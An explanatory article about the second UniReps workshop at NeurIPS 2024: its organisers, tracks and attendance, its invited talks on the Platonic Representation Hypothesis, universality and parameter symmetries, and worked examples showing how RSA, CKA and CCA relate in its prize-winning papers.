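# The second UniReps workshop at NeurIPS 2024: organisers, speakers, tracks and papers

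## What was the 2024 UniReps workshop, and how did it differ from the first?

UniReps (Unifying Representations in Neural Models) is a research workshop on why separately trained neural networks, and also brains, come to process the same inputs in similar ways. Its second edition took place in Vancouver on 14 December 2024, as part of NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. The organisers wanted to bring together machine-learning researchers, neuroscientists and cognitive scientists because all three groups study this phenomenon, often with different tools. On the workshop's site, UniReps' *Unifying Representations in Neural Models* (2024), they ask when, how and why different neural models, meaning both brains and artificial networks, learn the same representations.

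### The ideas behind the question

A representation is the pattern of internal activity that a network or brain produces for an input. When an image-recognition network processes a photograph of a cat, each unit in a given layer produces a number, and the list of those numbers is the layer's representation. For a brain, the equivalent is a set of measurements, such as the firing rates of a few hundred neurons. For n inputs and a layer of d units, the representations form a table with n rows and d columns.

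Representational similarity is how alike two systems' representations of the same inputs are, by some stated measure. Each network's representations can be written as a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Comparing two such tables entry by entry does not work, because the fifth unit in one network need not do the same job as the fifth unit in another, and the layers may differ in size. Suppose a layer with two units gives (1, 0) for a cat, (1, 1) for a dog and (5, 0) for a lorry, while a layer in another network gives (0, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 5). No row matches, but the second set of points is the first rotated by 90 degrees, so the distances between inputs are the same. In both networks the cat and dog are 1 apart, the cat and lorry 4, and the dog and lorry about 4.1. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, therefore compares two systems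 through their tables of distances between pairs of inputs.

Whether two representations count as similar depends on how similarity is defined. In *Preface of UniReps*, the introduction to the first edition's proceedings, Fumero, Dominé and colleagues (2023) stress that the answer also varies with the assumptions about the data and the model, and that two representations may match only after a linear transformation, which multiplies one of them by a fixed matrix. A rotation is a linear transformation that preserves all distances. Other linear transformations can stretch some directions and shrink others, so two systems can match "up to a linear transformation" and still differ in which inputs lie close together.

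Two engineering techniques make the question practical. Model merging combines the weights of separately trained networks (the numbers that training adjusts) into one network. If one copy of an image network was trained on bird photographs and another on car photographs, the simplest merge averages their weights entry by entry, in the hope that the resulting network recognises both. This can fail even when the two networks compute exactly the same thing. Swapping two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves a network's outputs unchanged, but averaging the original with the swapped version puts a blend of two unrelated units in each of the two positions. Linear mode connectivity, a related topic on the workshop's list, concerns whether the error stays low along the whole straight line between two trained networks. For weights θ_A and θ_B, this line is (1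 − t)θ_A + tθ_B, with t going from 0 to 1, and the plain average is the point t = 1/2.

Model stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually with a small trained layer in between that converts one representation into the other. For example, the first half of network A could process a photograph of an animal, and the second half of network B could classify it. If accuracy stays high, A's representation contains the information that B's later layers use, and a simple conversion is enough to make it usable. Stitching is therefore both a way to reuse parts of networks and a test of how similar their representations are.

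Fumero and colleagues divide the subject into "when", "why" and "what for". The "when" is about measuring the conditions under which similar representations appear and the transformations that relate them. For the "why", they point to learning dynamics, meaning how a representation changes during training, and to identifiability, meaning whether the data and the task force every successful training run to reach the same representation, up to some simple change. The "what for" includes merging, stitching and more efficient fine-tuning, as well as work across brains and machines, such as models that reconstruct an image from a scan of the viewer's brain.

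### Organisers, tracks and review

NeurIPS's event page, *UniReps*, lists six organisers for the 2024 edition: Marco Fumero (Institute of Science and Technology Austria), Clémentine Dominé (University College London), Donato Crisostomi (Sapienza University of Rome), Kimberly Stachenfeld (Google DeepMind), Zorah Lähner (University of Bonn) and Luca Moschella. Lähner headed Bonn's geometry in machine learning group and was a principal investigator at the Lamarr Institute, which announced the event in *Workshop at NeurIPS 2024* (2024). The organisers' site omits Moschella, but the proceedings list Moschella as an editor. The workshop had given Moschella's affiliation as Sapienza a year earlier. The programme chairs, Irene Cannistraci and Valentino Maiorca, were also at Sapienza.

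Authors could submit to a proceedings track or an extended abstract track. According to the organisers' nearly identical descriptions from 2023 and 2025, the proceedings track publishes complete papers in a volume, while the extended abstract track accepts early results, instructive negative findings and opinion pieces, and does not archive them. The extended abstract track suits authors who want comments on unfinished work and plan to publish a full version elsewhere. In 2023 and 2025, papers from both tracks went into the poster session, and the organisers picked some for short talks.

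The 2024 workshop probably limited full papers to 9 pages and extended abstracts to 4. UniReps (2023) set these limits, not counting references, in the first call for papers, which also required authors to remove their names and did not require reviewers to read supplementary material. UniReps' *Call For Papers* for 2025 set the same page limits. The published 2024 papers run from 10 to 18 printed pages, but these lengths do not settle what the limits were, because the 2023 and 2025 limits left out references and appendices.

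In a post about the day, UniReps (2024) reported 106 submissions, a programme committee of 181 members, more than 1,000 participants and 25 proceedings papers. The published *Proceedings of UniReps* (2024), volume 285 of the conference and workshop series Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), contains 24 papers and a preface. The organisers do not seem to have counted the preface as the 25th paper, because for 2025 they reported 30 proceedings papers and that year's volume has 30 papers plus a preface. Perhaps one of the 2024 papers dropped out before publication, since the organisers wrote their post while the volume was still in preparation. Neither figure gives an acceptance rate, because the post does not break down the 106 submissions by track.

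The organisers state in the 2025 call that no reviewer in either earlier year had more than two papers, at most one of them a full paper. This is plausible for 2024. With two papers each, the 181 people on the committee could have written 362 reviews, enough for three per submission, but the 2024 post gives no review total to check this against. For 2023, Fumero and colleagues credit 156 reviewers with 474 reviews, about three each, which conflicts with the stated limit. Either some reviewers exceeded the limit that year or the 474 includes something other than ordinary reviews.

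### Comparison with the 2023 edition

The first edition took place in New Orleans on 15 December 2023. Its site, UniReps' *Unifying Representations in Neural Models* (2023), describes the workshop's purpose in the same words as the 2024 site, and the second preface, *Preface of UniReps* by Domine, Fumero and colleagues (2024), repeats the abstract of the first. The two editions differed in their organisers, attendance and format.

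| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | New Orleans | Vancouver |
| Organisers | Fumero, Dominé, Emanuele Rodolà, Francesco Locatello, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Mathilde Caron | Fumero, Dominé, Lähner, Crisostomi, Moschella, Stachenfeld |
| Chairs | Crisostomi and Moschella (programme), Antonio Norelli (panel) | Cannistraci and Maiorca (programme) |
| Committee | 156 reviewers, 474 reviews | 181 members |
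| Attendance | 800 in person, 50 online | Over 1,000 |
| Topics on one year's list only | Symmetry and equivariance; multimodal learning | Latent space alignment; concept-based learning |
| Mentoring | One-to-one | Round tables |
| Poster session | 2 hours 15 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Awards slot | None | 15 minutes, with closing remarks |

Only Fumero and Dominé organised both editions. Crisostomi and Moschella, programme chairs in 2023, became organisers in 2024, and the two new programme chairs, Cannistraci and Maiorca, had reviewed for the first edition. Most of the posts thus went to people who had worked on the first edition, many of them from one university. All three chairs of 2023 were at Sapienza, where Rodolà leads a research group in which Fumero had been a doctoral student. Lähner and Stachenfeld came from outside that circle.

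The attendance figures come from the organisers and are not quite comparable. The organisers counted 850 people in 2023, with separate figures for those in the room and those online, but gave only a round "over 1,000" for 2024. That number may also include people online, since the sign-up form described a hybrid event. On these figures, attendance grew by at least 18%, while the committee grew by 16%.

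The list of topics changed little between the two workshops. UniReps (2024) named eleven topics in its sign-up form, eight of which were also in the 2023 call, including merging and stitching, RSA, identifiability and learning dynamics. The form added latent space alignment, which means finding a map from one network's representations to another's, and concept-based learning, in which a network bases its output on concepts that people can name, such as "has wings". It also narrowed "representational alignment" to alignment in the cognitive sciences. It dropped multimodal learning, which combines different kinds of data, such as text and images, and symmetry and equivariance, which concerns networks whose responses change predictably when the input is shifted or rotated. These omissions mean little, since an invited talk in 2024 dealt with symmetries in networks' weights and the proceedings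 include a paper on multimodal models and the brain.

Both programmes had six half-hour invited talks, 75 minutes of contributed talks and a 45-minute panel. In 2023 UniReps scheduled posters from 15:15 to 17:30. In 2024 the posters followed the awards ceremony and ran only from 15:45 to 17:00, so a larger crowd had an hour less to talk to authors, although the organisers wanted informal exchange.

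Mentoring also changed. In 2023 the organisers promised to match each junior researcher with a senior one and schedule a meeting for them during a coffee break. They also sent experienced participants to the posters of authors who had asked for feedback, an idea borrowed from other machine-learning events. For 2024 they announced round tables during the coffee breaks and lunch. The organisers gave no reason for the switch, but round tables would suit a bigger event because one senior researcher can advise several people at once.

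Prizes appear to have been new in 2024, when the organisers gave a best-paper award and an honourable mention in each track, and another award to a reviewer. The 2023 programme has no slot for a ceremony, though the organisers could have given prizes without one, and the description of the format by Fumero and colleagues mentions no prizes. The earliest awards post on the workshop's blog is for 2024, but this is weak evidence because the blog may not have existed in 2023.

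### After 2024

In 2025 the organisers began holding events more than once a year. With ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, they started a monthly online series that pairs a keynote by a senior researcher with a short talk by a junior one. UniReps' *Community* (2025) lists a session on 29 May 2025, and ELLIS (2026) advertised another for 27 August 2026. They also held a London meetup with University College London's NeuroAI community in September 2025, which UniReps (2025) opened to everyone from undergraduates to professors. The third edition followed in San Diego on 6 December 2025. Dominé, Fumero and Lähner stayed on, and UniReps' *Unifying Representations in Neural Models* (2025) names Alex Williams and Bo Zhao as the new organisers. Submissions nearly doubled to 205, according to UniReps (2025), and the committee grew to 281 members, who wrote 521 reviews. The accepted work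 comprised 88 extended abstracts, 30 proceedings papers, 15 posters of papers from the main conference and 7 blog posts. The blog posts belonged to a separate, peer-reviewed track for early results, tutorials and opinion pieces. That track was older than the 2025 edition, since the UniReps blog lists an article on the spatial reasoning of multimodal language models just below the 2024 awards post. But the organisers' figures for 2024 include neither blog posts nor posters of main-conference papers, so part of the rise in submissions may reflect a wider choice of formats. On 25 May 2026, UniReps' *Call for Program Committee* (2026) announced plans for a fourth edition at NeurIPS 2026 and asked for reviewers. However, UniReps is not on the preliminary list of accepted workshops that NeurIPS (2026) published on 10 August. The list contains 102 workshops, chosen from 454 valid proposals, to be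 held in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta from 11 to 13 December. NeurIPS named only the successful proposals, so it is unclear whether it rejected UniReps or the organisers never applied.

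## What did the invited speakers and the panel address?

The six invited talks covered how representations form during training, how to compare them across networks and brains, whether large models share them, and why averaging the weights of two networks often fails. UniReps published the titles, but NeurIPS left the abstracts blank, so papers from the same period are the best guide to the talks by Phillip Isola, Neel Nanda and Stefanie Jegelka. For the talks by Erin Grant, SueYeon Chung and Marco Cuturi, the titles indicate little more than the subject.

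The organisers had listed Jonathan Frankle of Databricks in the sign-up form for the NeurIPS workshop, and the Lamarr Institute had announced Nina Miolane of UC Santa Barbara, but neither is in the final schedule.

### Learning dynamics and comparisons with brains

Grant, of the Gatsby unit at University College London, opened with *Learning dynamics describe the computational role of (universal) representations*. According to the abstract of *When Representations Align*, a related 2023 talk on SlidesLive, vision transformers match human neural responses to natural images about as well as convolutional networks do, although the two designs process images differently. Similarity at the end of training does not reveal its cause. The task may require that representation, or the training procedure may favour it over others that would work equally well. Following the weights through training can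 help separate these explanations. In a two-layer linear network, for example, gradient descent from small starting weights first learns the strongest patterns linking inputs to outputs, so separate runs pass through similar stages.

Chung, of the Flatiron Institute and New York University, followed with *Interpretable Theories for Comparing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. Such comparisons are difficult partly because neuroscientists record only a small sample of a brain's neurons, for a limited set of stimuli, and the sample size affects the similarity score. Chung co-wrote a 2025 paper on this problem. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) cite it in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* among the corrections for centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that compares two systems' tables of inner products between pairs of inputs.

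### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Isola's talk, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, had the same title as a paper that Isola and three MIT colleagues had published that year. A July talk with that title at ICML, another machine-learning conference, used the paper's abstract (ICML, *Keynote*, 2024), so the Vancouver talk probably stayed close to the paper too.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. For example, a photograph of a cat and a sentence about the cat both carry information about the same animal. As a vision model trained only on photographs and a language model trained only on text improve, they should therefore become more alike in which things they represent as similar. The name refers to Plato's allegory of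 the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

To test this, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models. For each image, they found the ten other images closest to it in the vision model's representation. They did the same for its caption in the language model, then counted how many of the ten neighbours the two lists had in common. With k neighbours and n pairs, the score is

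score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᵢ(image) ∩ Nᵢ(text)| / k.

If the two lists for a photograph share two items out of ten, that photograph contributes 0.2. It was unclear which layers should correspond, so they computed the score for every pair and kept the maximum.

Unrelated representations would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, before this search over layers. The highest score was 0.16, so on average fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference. They rely more on the trend that language models that predicted text better also aligned better with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of 19 tasks also had representations more similar to each other's.

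Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for just a few, so broadly trained models have fewer ways to differ. Larger models are more likely to find the best available representation. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and the researchers expect this tendency to strengthen as networks get larger.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world of discrete events. In that world, a camera or a text assigns each event its own unique observation. A contrastive learner, which learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs, can reach a representation f with

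⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant.

The right-hand side depends only on how often a and b occur, separately and together. Those frequencies are the same for images and text, so both learners reach the same table of inner products. Real data break the one-to-one assumption, since a caption omits most of an image and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that missing information may limit alignment, and longer captions increased alignment in their test.

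### Later tests of the hypothesis

Work in 2025 supported the idea that vision and language models share a coarse structure. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that alignment between the models collapsed after edits that changed the meaning of the material, but barely changed after edits to its appearance. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) found that similarity scores separated matching images and captions from plainly wrong pairs, but hardly at all from pairs that differed in a detail, which suggests the agreement may be quite coarse.

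Gröger and colleagues then questioned the scores. CKA between unrelated representations has a baseline that grows roughly as d/n, where d is the representations' width and n is the number of inputs, so wider models look more alike. Deeper models offer more pairs of layers, and the maximum over more pairs is higher by chance. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times, repeating the whole calculation each time, including the search over layers. They measured how far the real score exceeded a threshold set from the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

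That conclusion may be too strong, because the correction itself can remove a trend. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the correction changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 for one family of language models. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching pair, the trend in corrected CKA kept its sign. They regard convergence in overall geometry as an open question.

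In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that agreement between models extends beyond neighbourhoods. They compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs, and found that models increasingly share these links. The trend flattened when they also required the links' lengths to match. However, Shi and colleagues calculate that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little to the evidence from neighbour overlap.

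In the most damaging result, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the pool of neighbours from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, and the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A car's nearest neighbour in a small pool may be any other car, but in a large pool a vision model can pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks one of the same make. Overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the pool. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to this change of scale, since ten neighbours in a larger pool cover shorter distances. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed well aligned in the same large pools, so models of one kind agree on fine distinctions that vision and language models mostly don't share.

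Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet photographs with generated captions to compare how models ranked the similarity of all pairs of images. Agreement between vision and language models improved with longer captions but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, reaching only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models.

Whether alignment keeps rising with ability depends on the data. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not follow the original trend line on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. The line predicted their alignment less accurately than their average would have. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models in November and recovered the trend with cleaner captions. The correlation between alignment and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 on the Wikipedia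 data and 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. Shortening those captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so length alone does not explain the difference. Alignment did not correlate significantly with performance on mathematical word problems.

With the detailed captions, neighbour overlap between vision and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues used samples of 1,024 pairs, so these results do not resolve the objection about large pools. The evidence supports growing agreement on broad categories, but not a single shared model of reality.

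*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that correlation cannot determine what an internal state represents. A state that is active for horses, and sometimes for cows seen in the dark, might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Better scores, or even perfect agreement between two models, could not settle it.

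### Optimal transport

After lunch, Cuturi, of Apple, gave the talk *On Using Optimal Transport Distances to Regularize Representation Learning*. In its simplest form, an optimal transport distance is the smallest total distance that one set of points must move to match another. For example, points at 0 and 4 can be moved onto points at 5 and 1 by sending 0 to 1 and 4 to 5, for a total distance of 2, whereas the other pairing gives a total of 8. Regularising training means adding a penalty to the error that the network minimises. A penalty based on optimal transport could keep a network's representations close to an even spread of points, or to another network's representations. It would not require knowing in advance which points correspond, which is useful when two networks have seen different data. Cuturi's title does not specify which sets of points the talk compared.

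### Universality in language models

Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithms a network has learned. In the title *Open Problems in Universality: A mechanistic interpretability perspective*, "universality" refers to the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features or mechanisms. This is a stronger claim than representational similarity, since two networks could represent their inputs similarly but use those representations differently.

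Language models' representations are very similar when compared as a whole. In tests by Koepke and colleagues, six models ranked the similarity of image descriptions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents a method for translating one text model's vectors into another's without paired examples. The translated vectors kept enough meaning to reveal attributes of the original documents. But models that represent an input similarly can still use it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), the CKA between language models was 0.875 before they made a decision and 0.274 afterwards.

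Nanda's earlier papers gave mixed evidence on whether different networks learn the same mechanisms. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda studied small networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, as in adding hours on a clock. The networks all used algorithms from one family, but the specific algorithm varied between training runs. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues compared five language models that differed only in their random starting point, and found that only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts across the models.

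Single neurons may be the wrong unit of comparison, since many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rebuild a model's activity from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan and colleagues (2024) matched features from different language models by correlating their activity, and found that the matched features had similar geometric relations to one another. This supports a weak form of universality.

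The dictionaries vary with the random seed used in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, changing only the seed. In one case, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, the runs shared only 30% of them. The subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests a similar result: "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

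This instability weakens the evidence both for and against universal features. If two dictionaries for one model differ, a difference between two models' dictionaries does not show that the models have different features. A match between a few selected features also does not show that most features are universal. One option is to build a common dictionary from the start, which is the subject of *SharedSAE* (2026). Even a successful common dictionary would not show whether the models use the shared features in the same way.

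### Parameter symmetries and averaging

Jegelka, of MIT and the Technical University of Munich, gave the last invited talk, *Parameter Symmetries in Neural Networks: what they affect and what to do with them*. A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its outputs the same, such as swapping hidden units. A very small example shows how a swap can damage averaging. The function relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Network A has two hidden units and computes relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x. Network B is A with its hidden units swapped, so it also computes x, but averaging the weights of A and B gives a network that outputs 0 for every x.

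| Network | Weights into the two units | Weights out of the two units | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | x |
| B | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | x |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both networks return their input exactly, but their average returns 0 for every input. Along the straight line from A to B, the output is (1 − 2t)²x, where t runs from 0 to 1. It falls to x/4 at t = 1/4 and 0 at t = 1/2, then rises back to x at t = 1. The two networks' representations are still equivalent. For x = 2, the hidden units give (2, 0) in A and (0, 2) in B, and the distance between any two inputs' representations is the same in both networks. If B's units are swapped back before averaging, the average also returns its input.

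Finding the right order is much harder in a real network, where a single layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orderings. Networks with ReLU units have a further symmetry, because doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it doesn't change the network's output.

In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman, Jegelka and colleagues (2024) tested what happens without these symmetries. In one design, they held some of the weights at random values throughout training, with a different pattern of fixed weights for each unit, so the units were no longer interchangeable. In another, they replaced the usual activation function, which treats every unit alike, with one that mixes the units through a fixed random matrix.

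They trained pairs of networks, averaged each pair, and measured how much the average's test loss exceeded the mean loss of the two originals. A difference of zero means that averaging did not raise the loss. They also tested Git Re-Basin, an existing method that reorders one network's units to match the other's.

| Network and data | Standard | Git Re-Basin | New activation | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
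| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.188 | about 0 | 0.117 | −0.012 |
| ResNet, small photographs | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
| ResNet 8 times as wide, small photographs | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |
| Graph network, research papers | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.901 | 0.095 |

Averaging the standard ResNets, which classified images into ten classes, produced networks that did worse than assigning every class equal probability, which would give a loss of about 2.3. With fixed weights, averaging the wide ResNets did almost no harm and needed no realignment.

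The two networks in each pair had the same fixed weights, which gave them a common frame of reference, but after training they were often about as far apart as standard networks are. The results don't prove that reordering is the only obstacle. Lim and colleagues note that Git Re-Basin may miss the best ordering, that other symmetries may matter, and that fixed weights may help for unrelated reasons. Averaging still made the narrower ResNet considerably worse.

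Removing symmetries also made training paths smoother. Along the straight line from starting weights to trained weights, the loss fell without interruption in 26.3% of 300 standard ResNets and in all 300 with fixed weights. However, the modified networks could take longer to train.

The averaging experiments test linear mode connectivity. Lim and colleagues credit the term to a 2020 paper by Frankle, the speaker announced earlier, and co-authors including Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, who helped organise the first UniReps.

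### The panel

The panel met before lunch. Its members were Matthew Leavitt, Grant and Alex Williams (NeurIPS, *Panel Discussion*, 2024). Leavitt trained as a neuroscientist and co-founded DatologyAI, a company that selects training data for AI models. Grant studies learning dynamics. Williams, of New York University, works on measures of representational similarity and co-wrote one of the workshop's prize-winning papers. NeurIPS lists a video of the session but gives no summary, and there appears to be no published transcript.

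## What did the prize-winning papers show?

UniReps named these winners in 2024:

- Best paper, proceedings track: *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, by Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024)
- Best paper, extended abstract track: *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, by Cheng and Antonello (2024)
- Honourable mention, proceedings track: *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, by Williams (2024)
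- Honourable mention, extended abstract track: *An Information Criterion for Controlled Disentanglement of Multimodal Data*, by Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2024)
- Best reviewer: Abhi Kamboj

Williams, who also sat on the panel, wrote one of these papers and co-wrote another. Jegelka, one of the invited speakers, co-wrote a third. UniReps announced the winners without explaining how it chose them.

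### How RSA, CKA and CCA are related

RSA and CKA usually give different numbers for the same data. Williams showed that they are largely the same calculation, apart from a centring step that RSA normally lacks.

CKA starts from inner products. For inputs i and j, multiply each unit's response to i by its response to j, and add up the products. The results fill a table K with a row and a column for every input. Centring subtracts from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds back the mean of the whole table, so that every row and column sums to zero. If A and B are the centred tables of two systems, then

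linear CKA = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖),

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It runs from 0 to 1.

RSA uses a table of distances, D, instead. The squared distance is a common choice, and it depends on the inner products in a simple way:

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

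The first term is constant along row i and the second is constant down column j, so centring removes both. The centred distance table is therefore −2 times the centred table of inner products. The factor −2 appears for both systems and cancels in the cosine, so RSA with centred tables and a cosine equals linear CKA.

Take three inputs and one neuron per system, with responses x = (−1, 0, 1) and y = (−1, −1, 2). Each set of responses averages zero, so the inner products need no further centring. The rows of the tables are:

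| | Inner products | Squared distances | Centred squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 0, −1), (0, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 4), (1, 0, 1), (4, 1, 0) | (−2, 0, 2), (0, 0, 0), (2, 0, −2) |
| y | (1, 1, −2), (1, 1, −2), (−2, −2, 4) | (0, 0, 9), (0, 0, 9), (9, 9, 0) | (−2, −2, 4), (−2, −2, 4), (4, 4, −8) |

For the inner products, the matching entries give ⟨A, B⟩ = 9 and the sizes of the tables are 2 and 6, so linear CKA is 9/(2 × 6) = 0.75. The centred distances give 36/(4 × 12), which is also 0.75.

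Many studies compute RSA differently. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, for example, correlates the entries above the diagonals of the two distance tables. Here those entries are (1, 4, 1) and (0, 9, 9), and their correlation is 0.5. The plain cosine of the uncentred tables is 0.83. The equivalence requires the cosine of the whole centred tables. Centring alone is not enough, because the entries above the diagonals of the centred tables, (0, 2, 0) and (−2, 4, 4), also have a correlation of 0.5. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains that the usual correlation discards the diagonal and the mean of the other entries, both of which CKA keeps.

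Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, gives one reason to include centring in RSA. If y is (1, −2, 1) instead, its CKA with x is 0, but the cosine of the raw distance tables is 1/3, the lowest value possible for any three points in a plane. Uncentred scores can therefore look better than they should. This argument applies only to the cosine, not to the more commonly used correlation, which is −1 here. Williams leaves the choice of whether to centre to further research, and notes that mathematicians had already published essentially the same equivalence for other purposes.

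In practice, results about one method, such as error bounds for CKA and statistical tests for RSA, also apply to the other. Faults carry over too, so the chance-level baseline that Gröger and colleagues corrected in CKA must also affect centred RSA.

CCA finds the weighted sum of units in one system and the weighted sum in the other that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. With d units per system, this gives correlations ρ₁ to ρ_d, and a common score is their mean square, (1/d) Σ ρᵢ². The example has only one pair, with a correlation of 3/√12, or about 0.87, so the score is 0.75, the same as for CKA.

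The two scores can differ when there are more neurons. Suppose one system has two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and a second is identical except that one neuron responds ten times as strongly. CCA still gives 1, but CKA falls to 0.71 because the stronger neuron dominates the second system's inner products. CCA is equivalent to CKA after whitening, which makes the neurons uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. This whitening makes CCA scores too high when there are few inputs. With three inputs and two neurons per system, almost any pair gets a perfect score.

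### Similarity as agreement between decoders

A score of 0.75 has no obvious practical meaning, so Harvey and colleagues interpreted it in terms of decoders. A linear decoder is a weighted sum of a system's units, chosen to approximate a target value for each input, such as 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. If the best decoders for two systems produce similar outputs on many such tasks, the same information is easy to extract from both.

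Let X be one system's table of responses, with each unit's mean subtracted, and let z be the list of targets for the n inputs. The decoder's weights w maximise

(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw.

The first term rewards an output Xw that matches the targets, and the second is a penalty whose form depends on G. The best output is K_X z, where K_X = (1/n) X G⁻¹ Xᵀ. The agreement between two systems on a task is the inner product of their best outputs. If the targets are uncorrelated between inputs and have equal variance, the average agreement over tasks is the sum of the products of matching entries in K_X and K_Y. If G also penalises only the size of the weights, dividing this average by the systems' agreement with themselves gives linear CKA.

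The same example shows this with three tasks, each of which singles out one input. Leaving out a constant factor, the outputs are:

| Targets | Best output from x | Best output from y | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 1, −2) | 3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −2) | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) | (−2, −2, 4) | 6 |

The total agreement is 9. The outputs' total agreement with themselves is 4 for x and 36 for y, so the score is 9/√(4 × 36) = 0.75. Because the score is an average, it can be high even when the outputs disagree for some sets of targets. For the targets (0, 3, 1), the outputs are (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −2), and their agreement is −3. Harvey and colleagues therefore also give formulas for the best and worst cases, which may be more useful than the average to someone comparing two systems for one specific purpose.

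CKA and CCA differ in the penalty placed on the decoder. If large weights are penalised, the decoder relies on strong signals and makes little use of weak ones, as in CKA. If only large outputs are penalised, it can freely amplify a weak signal, and the average agreement becomes the CCA score. In a brain, the first penalty could represent the resources needed to build strong synapses, and the second the energy used by activity. Choosing between the measures therefore involves an assumption about what the next layer or brain area can use. Ridge regression, a standard way to fit decoders, combines both penalties and leads to another existing measure, the GULP distance.

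The Procrustes distance has a more geometric definition. It is the distance left after rotating or reflecting one set of responses to fit the other as closely as possible:

P(X, Y) = min ‖X − YR‖, over all rotations and reflections R.

If one system has fewer units, columns of zeros make up the difference. With one neuron, R can only be 1 or −1, and in the example the smaller distance is √2.

Harvey and colleagues proved that this distance limits how much decoders can differ. Their proof builds on work from the first UniReps by Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), who related Procrustes distance to a measure that works directly on tables of inner products. Let E be the average squared difference between the two systems' best outputs, and let R_Δ be the effective number of directions over which K_X and K_Y differ. When both tables have diagonals that sum to 1, and P is the distance between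 the correspondingly normalised responses,

P⁴/R_Δ ≤ E ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R_Δ.

If P is small, E must therefore be small too, but a small E does not imply a small P. If P² is 1, half its maximum, E lies between 0.5 and 1.5 when R_Δ is 2, and between 0.05 and 0.15 when R_Δ is 20. Two systems can differ considerably in shape while their decoders produce nearly the same outputs, if the difference is spread over many directions.

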